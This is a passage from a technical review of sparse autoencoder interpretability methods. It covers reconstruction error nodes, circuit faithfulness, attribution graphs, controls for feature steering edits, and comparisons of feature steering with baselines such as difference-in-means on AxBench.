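Part of the instability comes from the order of the calculation. Marks and colleagues' formula averages the metric over all prompts before dividing, whereas the replication averaged the ratios of individual prompts. Suppose m(∅) is 0 on two prompts. On one, the full model scores 5 and the circuit scores 2.5, a ratio of 0.5. On the other, the full model scores 0.1 and the circuit scores 0.5, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is 2.75, but dividing the average metrics gives 3 ÷ 5.1 = 0.59. The drop from 0.833 to 0.526 therefore doesn't show that the original scores were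 inflated by the same amount. The replication also selected its circuit nodes with attribution patching rather than integrated gradients.

Averaging over prompts before dividing makes the score more stable but still hides clusters. Filtering restricts the result to the third of prompts on which the model is confident. Plotting the circuit's metric against the full model's, with one point per prompt, avoids the division and makes both problems visible.

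### How early errors feed into later features

The same researchers investigated what the error nodes affect downstream. In the Gemma-2-2B circuit, the most influential errors were at the last token of the relative clause, in many consecutive layers before a "plural subject" feature at layer 18. They suspected that these errors contained intermediate steps in computing that feature. If so, restoring the feature should make up for the loss of the errors.

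They replaced the residual-stream errors at that token with their averages, in every layer except the last two, and let the other nodes change in response. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then repeated the ablation while restoring chosen features to their strengths from the ordinary run. Restoring one feature wasn't enough, but restoring about 25 in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the version of the experiment. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect.

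Much of the early errors' influence therefore seems to reach the output through labelled features in later layers, so the error's share of the effect depends on which layer the experimenter measures. For example, an influence that passes through the error at layer 14 may pass through features by layer 19.

It also means that effects from different layers can't be added together, so a total effect can be divided between features and errors only within one layer. Suppose patching an early error raises a later feature by 1, which raises the output by 3. Patching the later feature directly by the same amount also raises the output by 3. Adding the two effects gives 6, although the total change is only 3.

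The restoration experiment doesn't prove that the later features carry all of the early errors' influence. Setting a feature to its ordinary strength supplies the right value regardless of what normally produces it, and some of the influence could also reach the output through later errors. An experimenter can test this by patching in an early error from the other text, holding the layer-19 features at their original strengths and recomputing the layer-19 error. Any change in the output must then have passed through that error. She can then repeat the patch while recomputing the features too, and compare the two changes to see how much of the effect depends on the features.

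### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use error nodes in a different kind of graph, which describes how a model produces its output on one prompt. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP output with its prediction leaves out the errors. When they did this with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were all ones that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

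To build a graph, the method adds back the errors from the prompt under study. It also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale activations. The adjusted model reproduces the original activations and output exactly on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes, and each contribution becomes an edge in the graph.

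Error nodes in the graph have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader can see which features an error affects but not what produced it. If an early feature affects the output by changing a later error, the graph shows the influence as starting at that error.

Two scores summarise how much influence comes from errors. Both use the absolute sizes of the edges, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The completeness score is the share of those inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, weighted towards nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at a token rather than an error, when traced back through the whole graph. The table gives scores from Ameisen and colleagues for one example prompt, using 10 million features in each case. The last column is 1 minus the replacement score.

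| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Influence starting at errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the difference in replacement scores probably comes from the length of the paths. On another prompt, paths from tokens to the output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If errors supplied 20% of the input at each of 2.3 steps, the fraction of the effect that traces back to tokens would be 0.8^2.3, or about 0.60. With separate transcoders, an error of 22% at each of 3.7 steps would give 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40. These rough figures are close to the replacement scores in the table, and they show that a modest error at each step can account for most of the effect when paths are long.

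Neither score measures a share of a causal effect, because taking absolute values counts two contributions that cancel as a large influence, and freezing attention leaves out any effect that works by changing where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs with ablations in the original model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another and the measured effect. Adding the error back makes the adjusted model match the original on the unedited prompt, but the two can still respond differently to an edit. When the same perturbation was applied to both models, their responses were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

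Published graphs usually omit many nodes as well. The default pruning removes about 90% of them and lowers completeness by roughly 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, a 236-node graph had a completeness of 0.87 and the default 55-node graph had 0.70, with the omitted nodes counted as errors.

Features can show the wrong mechanism even when the error carries only a small share of the effect. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder represented a circuit of several successive steps as a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties encouraged it to do so. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* graphs the direct effects of each active feature, error node and input token, and lets users set features to chosen values. Testing the graph's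 predictions with such edits is how users find out whether the model uses the steps shown.

### Ablation values, self-repair and mixed activations

Zero ablation removes information that all the prompts share, such as the presence of a relative clause, while mean ablation preserves it. In the replication on Gemma-2-2B, zero ablation of the errors reduced faithfulness more than mean ablation did, but for features the choice made little difference. This suggests that the errors contain a good deal of information about the task as a whole, as well as about the particular prompt.

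Li and Subramani compared the two methods on larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and on individual neurons. The drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for the larger components and between 0.80 and 0.86 for neurons. The comparison didn't include error nodes, so it doesn't show whether the methods agree for those. Someone who ablates errors should report results from both methods, or patch from a paired text if the claim is only about what differs between the two texts.

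An error can seem less important than it is because later parts of a model sometimes compensate for an ablated component, which is called self-repair, and neighbouring layers may hold copies of the same information. In the replication, ablating the errors in a few adjacent layers before layer 10 left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, while ablating them throughout layers 11 to 18 reduced it to 0.3. Adding up the results of small ablations could therefore miss a large joint effect, so experimenters should also ablate the errors of several layers together.

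The activations in the two mixed runs may be unlike any that a text produces. The experimenter can quickly check for this by running the encoder on each mixed activation. If the feature strengths it returns are far from those the experimenter set, the SAE no longer describes the activation in the intended way. Agreement is only weak reassurance, because later layers may respond to properties that the encoder ignores.

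### Does the error carry information or keep activations familiar?

Researchers disagree about why ablating errors does so much damage. The errors may contain information that later layers need, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Alternatively, the features may already contain that information, but later layers can't process it properly when the activation lacks its usual error. If so, the damage comes more from the edit itself than from concepts missing from the features.

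Supplying the plural-subject features directly will help if the missing information was in the error, but it will also help if later layers can't compute those features from an unfamiliar activation. The restoration experiment is therefore compatible with both explanations.

Patching gives better evidence. When the researchers replaced error nodes with those from the text with the other subject number, the model's preference moved towards the other verb form. If the error only kept activations familiar, this swap should not favour either form. Their gradient estimates for these nodes also correlated almost perfectly with the effects of exact patching at the two token positions they checked. So at least part of the error's effect seems to come from information about grammatical number.

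The zero-ablation results also fit poorly with the idea that familiarity explains everything. Replacing errors with zero should move activations further from their normal range than replacing them with averages. Yet after zero ablation, restoring the top 100 features in layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness back to 1.0, a better recovery than after mean ablation. The researchers found this surprising and had no firm explanation.

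Training a classifier to read information from the error gives weaker evidence than patching, because even an accurate classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. One member of the team trained linear classifiers to detect properties such as whether a statement about a city was true. The classifiers at first seemed more accurate on the error than on the full activation, but fitting them with a better method removed that advantage.

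A test with two donor texts could distinguish between the explanations. It would replace only the error at the last token of "The girls that the assistants hate", once with the error from "The boys that the teachers see" and once with the error from "The boy that the teachers see". Both replacements mix unrelated sentences, but only the second comes from a sentence with a singular subject.

| Source of the error | If it only keeps activations familiar | If it also carries the subject's number |
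|---|---|---|
| "The boys that the teachers see" | Preference for the plural verb weakens | Preference for the plural verb weakens |
| "The boy that the teachers see" | It weakens by about the same amount | It weakens further or reverses |

The difference between the two patched runs measures the effect of number information in the error. The change they share relative to the unedited original estimates the disruption from mixing unrelated texts. An experimenter would need many sets of sentences, because any one donor might differ from the original in a way that affects the output but is unrelated to number.

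She could then repeat the test with the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If the effect passed through the linear part, that would suggest it comes from features that a larger dictionary might learn. An effect through the nonlinear part would be harder to interpret, since Engels and colleagues found some learnable structure there too.

### Consistency and specificity of feature circuits

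A circuit found by averaging over prompts may leave out features that matter on a particular prompt. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including two-digit addition, multiple-choice science questions and choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. For each example, they defined a circuit as the 10% of features with the highest scores. The task's shared circuit contained the features that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

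They measured consistency as the average share of an individual circuit that belongs to the shared one. They measured specificity as the loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating other tasks' circuits. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B, with the specificity gap as a percentage of the unablated model's accuracy.

| Unit | Consistency | Specificity gap |
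|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

The large components appear in almost every circuit, but ablating one task's circuit does as much damage to other tasks as to its own. Feature circuits are much more specific and vary from one example to the next. They are also about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. A dictionary four times as wide didn't improve consistency on the three tasks that Li and Subramani checked.

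Low consistency may help explain why the relative-clause circuit worked on only half of its prompts, though nobody has tested this on the same data. If different sentences rely on different features, no small fixed set of features will work for all of them. An error node in that circuit might partly make up for the missing features, because it holds whatever the dictionary leaves out on each prompt. An error node is also a coarse unit, like an MLP block, so if ablating it damages one task, researchers should repeat the ablation on unrelated tasks before treating the damage as specific.

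In the name-completion task, ablating the circuit's 256 shared features left accuracy at 100%, but this does not show that the error alone supports the behaviour. When Li and Subramani ablated each example's own top features, the log probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, so the probability itself fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

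Their study doesn't measure the error's share, because they froze every layer's error at its value from the unablated run. The SAEs left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and that part of the activation stayed intact during each ablation. On four of the six tasks, ablating the shared features still reduced accuracy by between 57% and 75% of its original value, on top of the loss from ablating a random set of the same size. The loss would probably have been greater if the errors had been free to change, as in the earlier toy example, where freezing the error hid most of an edit's effect.

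## Checking that an edit works through the feature it names

Adding s·dᵢ moves an activation along feature i's decoder direction, but this may not simply increase feature i in the SAE's encoding. The encoder computes every feature's strength from the whole activation, so the edit can also switch on other features or change the error. Experimenters can check for these changes by encoding the edited activation again. They can then use controls on the edit's direction, size and context to test whether its effect on the output is specific to the feature.

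### The re-encoding check

The check takes one extra pass through the SAE for each edited activation:

1. Encode the original activation h, and save the strengths z and the error e.
2. Make the error-preserving edit, h* = h + s·dᵢ.
3. Encode h* to get new strengths z*. Decode them and subtract the result from h* to get the new error e*.
4. Compare the change in feature i with the intended step s, list the other features that changed most, and compute the change in the error.

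The changes always add up to the edit:

s·dᵢ = Σⱼ (z*ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ + (e* − e)

Suppose an SAE has two features and no decoder bias. Feature A has decoder direction (1, 0) and strength 0.9h₁. Feature B has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 0.5h₁ − 1.5, or zero if that is negative. The activation is h = (2, 1), and the experimenter adds twice A's decoder direction to get (4, 1).

| Part | Before | After | Share of the edit |
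|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1.8 | 3.6 | (1.8, 0) |
| Feature B | 0 | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Error | (0.2, 1) | (0.1, 0.6) | (−0.1, −0.4) |
| Total | | | (2, 0) |

When the SAE encodes the edited activation h*, feature A rises by 1.8 instead of 2, feature B switches on, and the error shrinks. The edit is still error-preserving, because the experimenter left the original error e in place when she built h*. The SAE divides h* between features and error differently than she did.

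Before the function σ sets most strengths to zero, the edit changes feature j's score by s times the dot product of j's encoder weights and dᵢ. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that this influence is directional, so editing feature A can switch on feature B even if editing B doesn't affect A. Cosine similarity between decoder directions is symmetric, so it can't fully predict which features an edit will switch on.

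The edit passes the check if feature i changes by about s and little else changes. The SAE then encodes the edited activation as one in which only that feature is stronger. The change may still have no effect on later layers, since they receive h* and not the strengths z*.

A feature that becomes active after an edit may not correspond to a change in h. In the example, the edit did not change the second entry of h. B adds 0.4 to that entry of the reconstruction, and the change in the error subtracts 0.4. Such cancellation means the encoder has represented the edit incorrectly. If other features change but the error hardly does, those features account for a real part of the movement along dᵢ, and the experimenter should test them too.

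The edit can also end up almost entirely in the reconstruction error. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a pre-activation of zero and a threshold of 3, and the edit raises the pre-activation by 2. The feature's activation stays at zero, so if no other feature responds, the whole edit becomes part of the error. Later layers still receive the edit, so the output may change even though no feature's activation did. In a TopK SAE, a feature that enters the top k displaces the weakest active feature, whose contribution then moves into the error.

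*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) applies a related test to the text that a steered model writes. It averages each feature's strength over steered outputs and over unsteered outputs, then takes the difference. For some features, including one for months, steering significantly changed other features but not the steered one. This mismatch could come from the encoder or from later layers. For example, a feature that fires on month names might promote the numbers that usually follow them.

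### Random directions of equal length

Adding any large enough vector to an activation can change the model's output, so the control is to replace s·dᵢ with random vectors of the same length, over many runs. The choice of random vector matters, as it does when comparing SAE errors with random noise. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) recommends using the difference between two real activations from other texts, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. An older baseline moved the activation towards another activation, which also subtracts part of the original, so it was an unfair comparison for edits that only add a vector.

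Steps of equal length can distort the activation by different amounts, because a step along h lengthens it and a step against h shortens it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) therefore matched both the length of the edited activation relative to the original (about 1.5) and the cosine similarity between the two (0.64).

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, against three features at once. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre turned into sentence templates filled with placeholder words. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 completions from this edit, compared with 6 of 2,400 from matched random directions. The random directions also reduced the variety of words in the output by a third, so the researchers compare the kinds of damage instead of treating the random edit as harmless.

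Pushing against any one of the three features with the same coefficient did not impair performance on these tasks, and the researchers conclude that the features are jointly necessary. That conclusion is stronger than the edit supports, because they subtracted a fixed vector at every token, including tokens where the features were inactive. An ablation would have left those tokens unchanged.

If random vectors of the same length as the edit change the output in the same way, the effect isn't specific to the feature. If they don't, the direction matters, but the effect could still depend on a neighbouring feature whose direction partly overlaps. Comparisons between methods also need to control for length. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* infers feature strengths in different ways while keeping the model, dictionary, feature group and sentence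 pair fixed, then compares the resulting edits under several controls on strength.

### Step size, sign and context

A feature's label can describe an edit's effect at one strength but not at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. The unedited model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the feature's direction with a coefficient of 1,000 reduced this to zero, the opposite of what the label suggests. At 500, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Steering a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B-it in the opposite direction produced fluent answers in the voice of a collective "we".

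Such switches may be uncommon. A planned search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent ones, because the steps that changed the model's style also damaged its text. Standard detectors for loops and abnormal length can miss this damage. In some settings they detected no breakdown even though word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. Experimenters should also measure word variety before they treat the result of a large step as a change of meaning.

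Running the edit with both signs separates directional effects from general disruption. Suppose adding 2dᵢ raises the metric by 3 and subtracting it lowers the metric by 1. The part of the effect that reverses with the sign is half the difference between the two changes, (3 − (−1)) ÷ 2 = 2, and the part that doesn't is half their sum, (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1. If nothing reverses, the edit may just be damaging the activation. Smaller steps help check this, because in a smooth model the non-reversing part shrinks faster than the reversing part as s approaches zero.

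The last control is to separate texts where the feature is naturally active from texts where it is inactive. Where it is active, ablating the feature tests whether the model uses it. Where it is inactive, ablation changes nothing, but adding the feature's direction tests whether that direction can introduce the concept. Passing only the addition test supports the claim that the direction can steer the model, but not the claim that the feature normally mediates the model's behavior.

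### Why natural activations don't determine an edit's effect

Researchers often choose features whose strength varies with a behaviour across ordinary texts. Guo and colleagues prove that this evidence does not in general determine the size, or even the sign, of an edit's effect. We can learn from ordinary texts only how the output varies among the activations those texts produce.

Suppose that natural activations have two entries, h₁ and h₂, that are always equal, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and that the output equals their common value. The later layers might compute h₁, h₂ or 4h₂ − 3h₁. All three rules give the same output on every text, so correlation or regression on natural activations cannot distinguish them. An edit that adds (1, 0) raises the output by 1 under the first rule, does nothing under the second and lowers it by 3 under the third.

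The proof likewise adds to the model's output a term that is zero at every natural activation but has an arbitrary slope in a direction in which those activations never vary. The argument applies when the average edit has a component in such a direction. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so nearly the whole steering step lay outside the directions observed, though more prompts would cover more directions.

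An experimenter with access to the model can compute the missing slope. Guo and colleagues use

α = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

where Δ(h) is the edit and ∇F(h) is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. This is the attribution patching estimate from earlier, with the edit in place of the difference between two texts.

They compared this estimate with one from a linear probe. They fit the output to the activation's component along the decoder direction at the final token, then used the fitted slope to predict the edit's effect. The two estimates can differ for three reasons. The slope across prompts may differ from the average of the slopes at individual prompts. The feature may vary together with directions or token positions that the edit doesn't change. In ablations, the step size may vary with the model's sensitivity to the step.

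The tests covered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE each, on tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. Among single-feature ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe can score below the 50% expected from random guessing because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. It often predicts zero because it uses only the final token, where many of these features never fire, so the gap partly reflects this restriction. Probes that averaged over positions fixed most of this problem but still overestimated the effects.

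For steering, the gradient estimate was almost exact at small steps. When the step equaled the feature's maximum activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times the maximum, it was off by more than half its size for most of them. The Golden Gate Bridge clamp, at ten times the maximum, was well beyond that range, so an edit that large needs a direct test at its actual strength.

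The gradient also helps choose features. In 28 comparisons across the four models, it identified the candidate with the largest steering effect 16 times, compared with three times for the importance score used to select the candidates and once for the size of the probe's slope.

All these edits keep the SAE's error, so the results don't measure its share of the behaviour.

### Features that match a concept but never fire

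Another way to choose a feature is to find the decoder direction closest to a known concept direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this method on a toy model that compresses 32 input variables into 8 numbers and reconstructs them. After training, the model represented 22 of the variables well and dropped the other 10.

Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the 8 numbers. One allowed four active features at a time and recovered the variables well, while another allowed 13 and recovered them poorly. For each of the 22 variables, Bal found the feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity, presented the variable on its own, and ablated the feature. Both the ablated run and its baseline used SAE reconstructions, so both left out the reconstruction error.

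In the first run, ablating 17 of the 22 matched features in the poorer SAE had no causal effect because they never fired for their variable. In the better SAE, 2 of 22 were inert. The 17 are 77% of all matched pairs. The paper's abstract describes them as 77% of the features that pass a cosine threshold of 0.90, but the paper mentions only one of the 17 as passing it.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with a procedure that gives identical results whenever it is run on the same system. In the better SAE, all 22 matches passed the threshold and two were again inert. In the poorer one, 18 passed and three were inert. The poorer SAE had originally recovered only about a tenth of the variables, so the second run tested a very different dictionary.

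The remaining failures occur because the toy model sometimes stores two variables along one line, in opposite directions. The SAE learns a single feature for the line, and its encoder passes only positive values, so the feature fires for one variable and never for the other. In one case, the feature had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.9997 with the variable it never fired for. Ablating the feature did not change that variable's output, but forcing it to a negative value raised the output 310 times as much as it moved the others on average. A researcher who kept the sign of the cosine would not have counted this as a match.

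The toy model's rates don't carry over to language models. Each SAE in the second audit came from one training run, and the ablations presented one variable at a time. Bal also tried 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 small, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven passed, and one of those never fired, so there are too few to give a rate.

Experimenters should count how often a feature fires on texts that contain the concept, which takes one batch through the encoder. If it never fires, ablating it can't change the model's behavior on those texts, and any information the model has about the concept must be in other features or the error. If it does fire, the experimenter still has to check that it doesn't fire on texts without the concept.

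### Whether a feature's effects agree across contexts

A single steering vector works best if the feature does the same thing wherever it fires. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether features do this, using three types of SAE at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the directions of the resulting changes in the logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities.

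Some features were selected for their role in linking cities to countries, and others because they fired on at least 90% of the prompts in tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule stated in the prompt. The table combines the three SAEs and leaves out features with too few usable contexts. A feature that appears in several of the prompt-based tasks counts once for each task.

| Selected for | Total | One shared direction | A few shared dimensions | No clear low-dimensional pattern |
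|---|---|---|---|---|
| City–country facts | 10,632 | 25 | 2,032 | 8,549 |
| Tasks set by the prompt | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 |

The other 26 city–country features had effects that pointed in opposite directions along one line or formed several distinct groups.

A feature can have a causal role even if its effects form a scattered pattern. A feature that helps copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects have to point in different directions. Hoang and colleagues confirmed that the prompt-based features matter by ablating each task's whole set with the error left in place. Ablating the nine features that a TopK SAE had for a word-lookup task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of the same size, with similar activation frequency and strength, left it at 93.6% on average. The chosen sets did more damage than the random ones in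 all 12 combinations of task and SAE.

Unlike the accuracy test, the comparison of directions left the reconstruction error out of both runs, so it may not reflect how the features act in the original model. Repeating the comparison with the error restored would show whether the effects become more or less consistent.

### Predicting side effects before an edit

Testing every feature in many contexts takes a lot of compute. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to use a feature's properties to predict how cleanly it would steer. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's decoder direction once, at the final token of each text, using a mix of texts where the feature was strongly active, weakly active or silent.

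Duan measured consistency as the average cosine similarity between the logit change in each context and the mean logit change. Duan measured side effects as the number of features in a later layer's SAE that changed by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the logit change. The predictors included how similar the feature's decoder direction was to others, which features fired together, and how strongly the direction affected the logits directly, but not activation strength. On features held out from fitting, the predictions had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with consistency and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features changed.

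Duan then used the predictions to select features and tested those features on new texts. Each cell gives the average for features predicted to be clean, then the average for those predicted to be messy.

| Model | Consistency (higher is better) | Side effects per unit of effect (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71 (not significant) |
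| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174, 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433, 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220, 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209, 0.281 |

Screening helped on both measures only in GPT-2 small. Even there, the benefit for side effects was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests, and it weakened when Duan doubled the step. The groups had 25 to 32 features each. The consistency score in the table ignores the sign of the cosine, so a feature that pushes the output in opposite directions in different contexts can still score high. Even so, the features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B scored only about 0.2, which fits Hoang and colleagues' finding that shared directions are rare.

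A good prediction can save time by ruling out poor candidates, but the edit still needs testing. Duan counted side effects only among frequently active features at the later layer. The count would therefore miss a side effect that passed through that layer's reconstruction error, although the denominator would include it if it changed the logits.

Features that are easy to steer don't necessarily have the most specific effects. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest step that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose decoder directions had many close neighbours generally needed smaller steps, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B. They suggest that adding one direction also moves the activation along its neighbours, which can help if the neighbours promote the same behaviour. In that case,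 part of the effect credited to the named feature comes from the neighbours. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, but in Duan's GPT-2 data, features with many close neighbours changed more features downstream.

### Telling the error apart from other features

Guo, Duan, Khan and their colleagues kept the edited layer's error, and Bal dropped it from both runs. Hoang and colleagues kept it in one test and dropped it in another. None of them varied the error alone, so a failure in their tests could come from the error or from other features. The table gives a way to separate these two causes.

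| Failed check | Evidence for other features | Evidence for the error |
|---|---|---|
| The named feature moves much less than intended | Other features account for most of the edit, and the error barely changes | The error accounts for most of the edit, and few features change |
| The feature never fires on texts with the concept, or ablating it does nothing | Ablating related features removes the behaviour | Patching in the error from a matched text without the concept removes it |
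| The effect varies across contexts | Swapping only the other features' strengths changes the effect | Swapping only the error changes the effect |

If random vectors of the same length work as well as dᵢ, the result doesn't support either explanation. The experimenter needs a smaller step or a different feature before trying to distinguish between the explanations.

If the related features and the error hold the same information, ablating the features alone or patching the error alone can have no effect, so the experimenter should also make both edits in one run.

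## Comparing feature steering with simple baselines

An edit can pass every check in the previous section and still steer worse than a vector that needs no SAE. A difference-in-means vector comes from whole activations, so it includes any information about the concept in the reconstruction error. A decoder direction contains only what the SAE learned for one feature. If the difference-in-means vector steers much better, this may be because the error contains information the feature lacks.

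### How AxBench scores a response

*AxBench* takes its concepts from the labels of the SAEs' features. Wu and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature descriptions written mostly by language models. They sampled 500 labels for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They steered the chat-tuned version of both models.

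Every concept therefore has a feature with its label, which should favour the SAEs. But a wrong label hurts only the SAE method, because that method has to use the feature the label came from, even if the feature does something else. The other methods learn from texts that match the label.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses to other instructions. Because different models wrote the two sets, the difference-in-means vector may also reflect differences between the two models' writing styles.

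To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and added the vector while it answered. They tried 14 strengths for each method and concept, chose the best one on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it related to the instruction (i), and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

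score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring. While steering with an alcohol feature, they asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly and then warned about excessive drinking. The response was rated 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its harmonic mean was 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. While steering with a China feature, they asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model described Beijing. That response was rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its harmonic mean was 0, although its ordinary average was 1.

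A response that ignores the concept also scores 0, so a zero can mean the edit was either too weak or too disruptive. The lowest score above zero is 1, which a response gets when all three of its ratings are 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means at most 16.5% of responses scored above zero.

### The results

The table gives averages over the four sites. Detection is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

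| Method | What steers the model | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A prompt about the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | A small set of extra trained weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | One direction, from mean activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Decoder direction of the labelled feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
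| SAE-A | Decoder direction of the feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | One direction, trained only to detect | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference-in-means outscored the SAE by a wider margin at the earlier layer of each model than at the later one. At the earlier layers, it scored 0.297 against the SAE's 0.177 in one model and 0.322 against 0.191 in the other. At the later layers, the scores were 0.178 against 0.151 and 0.158 against 0.140. Wu and colleagues also compared the two methods concept by concept at layer 31 of the larger model, where difference-in-means won only 52% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The claim that a simple baseline steers better than an SAE feature is therefore well supported for the earlier layers but only weakly for the later ones.

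These scores test the steering claim, so a high score doesn't establish mediation and a low score doesn't rule it out. A feature that mediates the effect could still steer badly on its own if it needs other features or a particular reconstruction error to act.

### What the gap can say about the error

The main experiments steered by addition, which keeps the reconstruction error, so none of the SAE's poor score comes from deleting it. The clamping variant also keeps the error, and it averaged only 0.088. Wu and colleagues noticed that the smallest clamp values affected the output much as the largest ones did. This is odd because clamping an inactive feature to 0.4 times its maximum should be a mild edit. The result needs an explanation before anyone treats the clamping score as a property of SAEs.

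The error could still matter if it holds information about the concept that the decoder direction lacks. In the toy model, the two texts have activations (2, 1) and (1, 0), so the difference-in-means vector is (1, 1). The feature's decoder direction is (1, 0), and the output is h₁ + 3h₂. A step of length 1 raises the output by 1 along the decoder direction and by about 2.83 along the difference-in-means vector, where the step is about (0.71, 0.71). The difference-in-means baseline steers better because it includes the second entry, which this SAE leaves in the error.

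But the scores would be the same if the SAE had another feature for the second entry, because the labelled feature's direction would still be (1, 0). So when a baseline such as difference-in-means beats a single feature, the gap doesn't show whether the missing information is in the error or in the rest of the dictionary.

Other results in the table suggest that access to the error isn't enough. A linear probe can also use any part of the activation, and it detects concepts almost perfectly, yet it steers worse than the SAE. Two methods that apply principal component analysis to whole activations also steer worse than the SAE, with averages of 0.127 and 0.105.

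Editing along one direction is not what limits the scores, because ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means both steer by adding a multiple of a fixed vector, yet ReFT-r1 scores 0.543, compared with 0.239 for difference-in-means. Both methods can use information in the error, so the gap can't come from a difference in access to it. The likely cause is that ReFT-r1's direction is trained for its effect on the output. During training, ReFT-r1 adds the direction to every activation in a text, scaled by the average of the highest detection scores in that text. Training adjusts the direction to make responses that contain the concept more likely, and pushes the remaining detection scores towards zero.

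The SAE scores 0.074 lower than difference-in-means. Even if reconstruction error caused this whole gap, the loss would be about a quarter the size of ReFT-r1's gain over difference-in-means.

### Base-model SAEs, labels and detection

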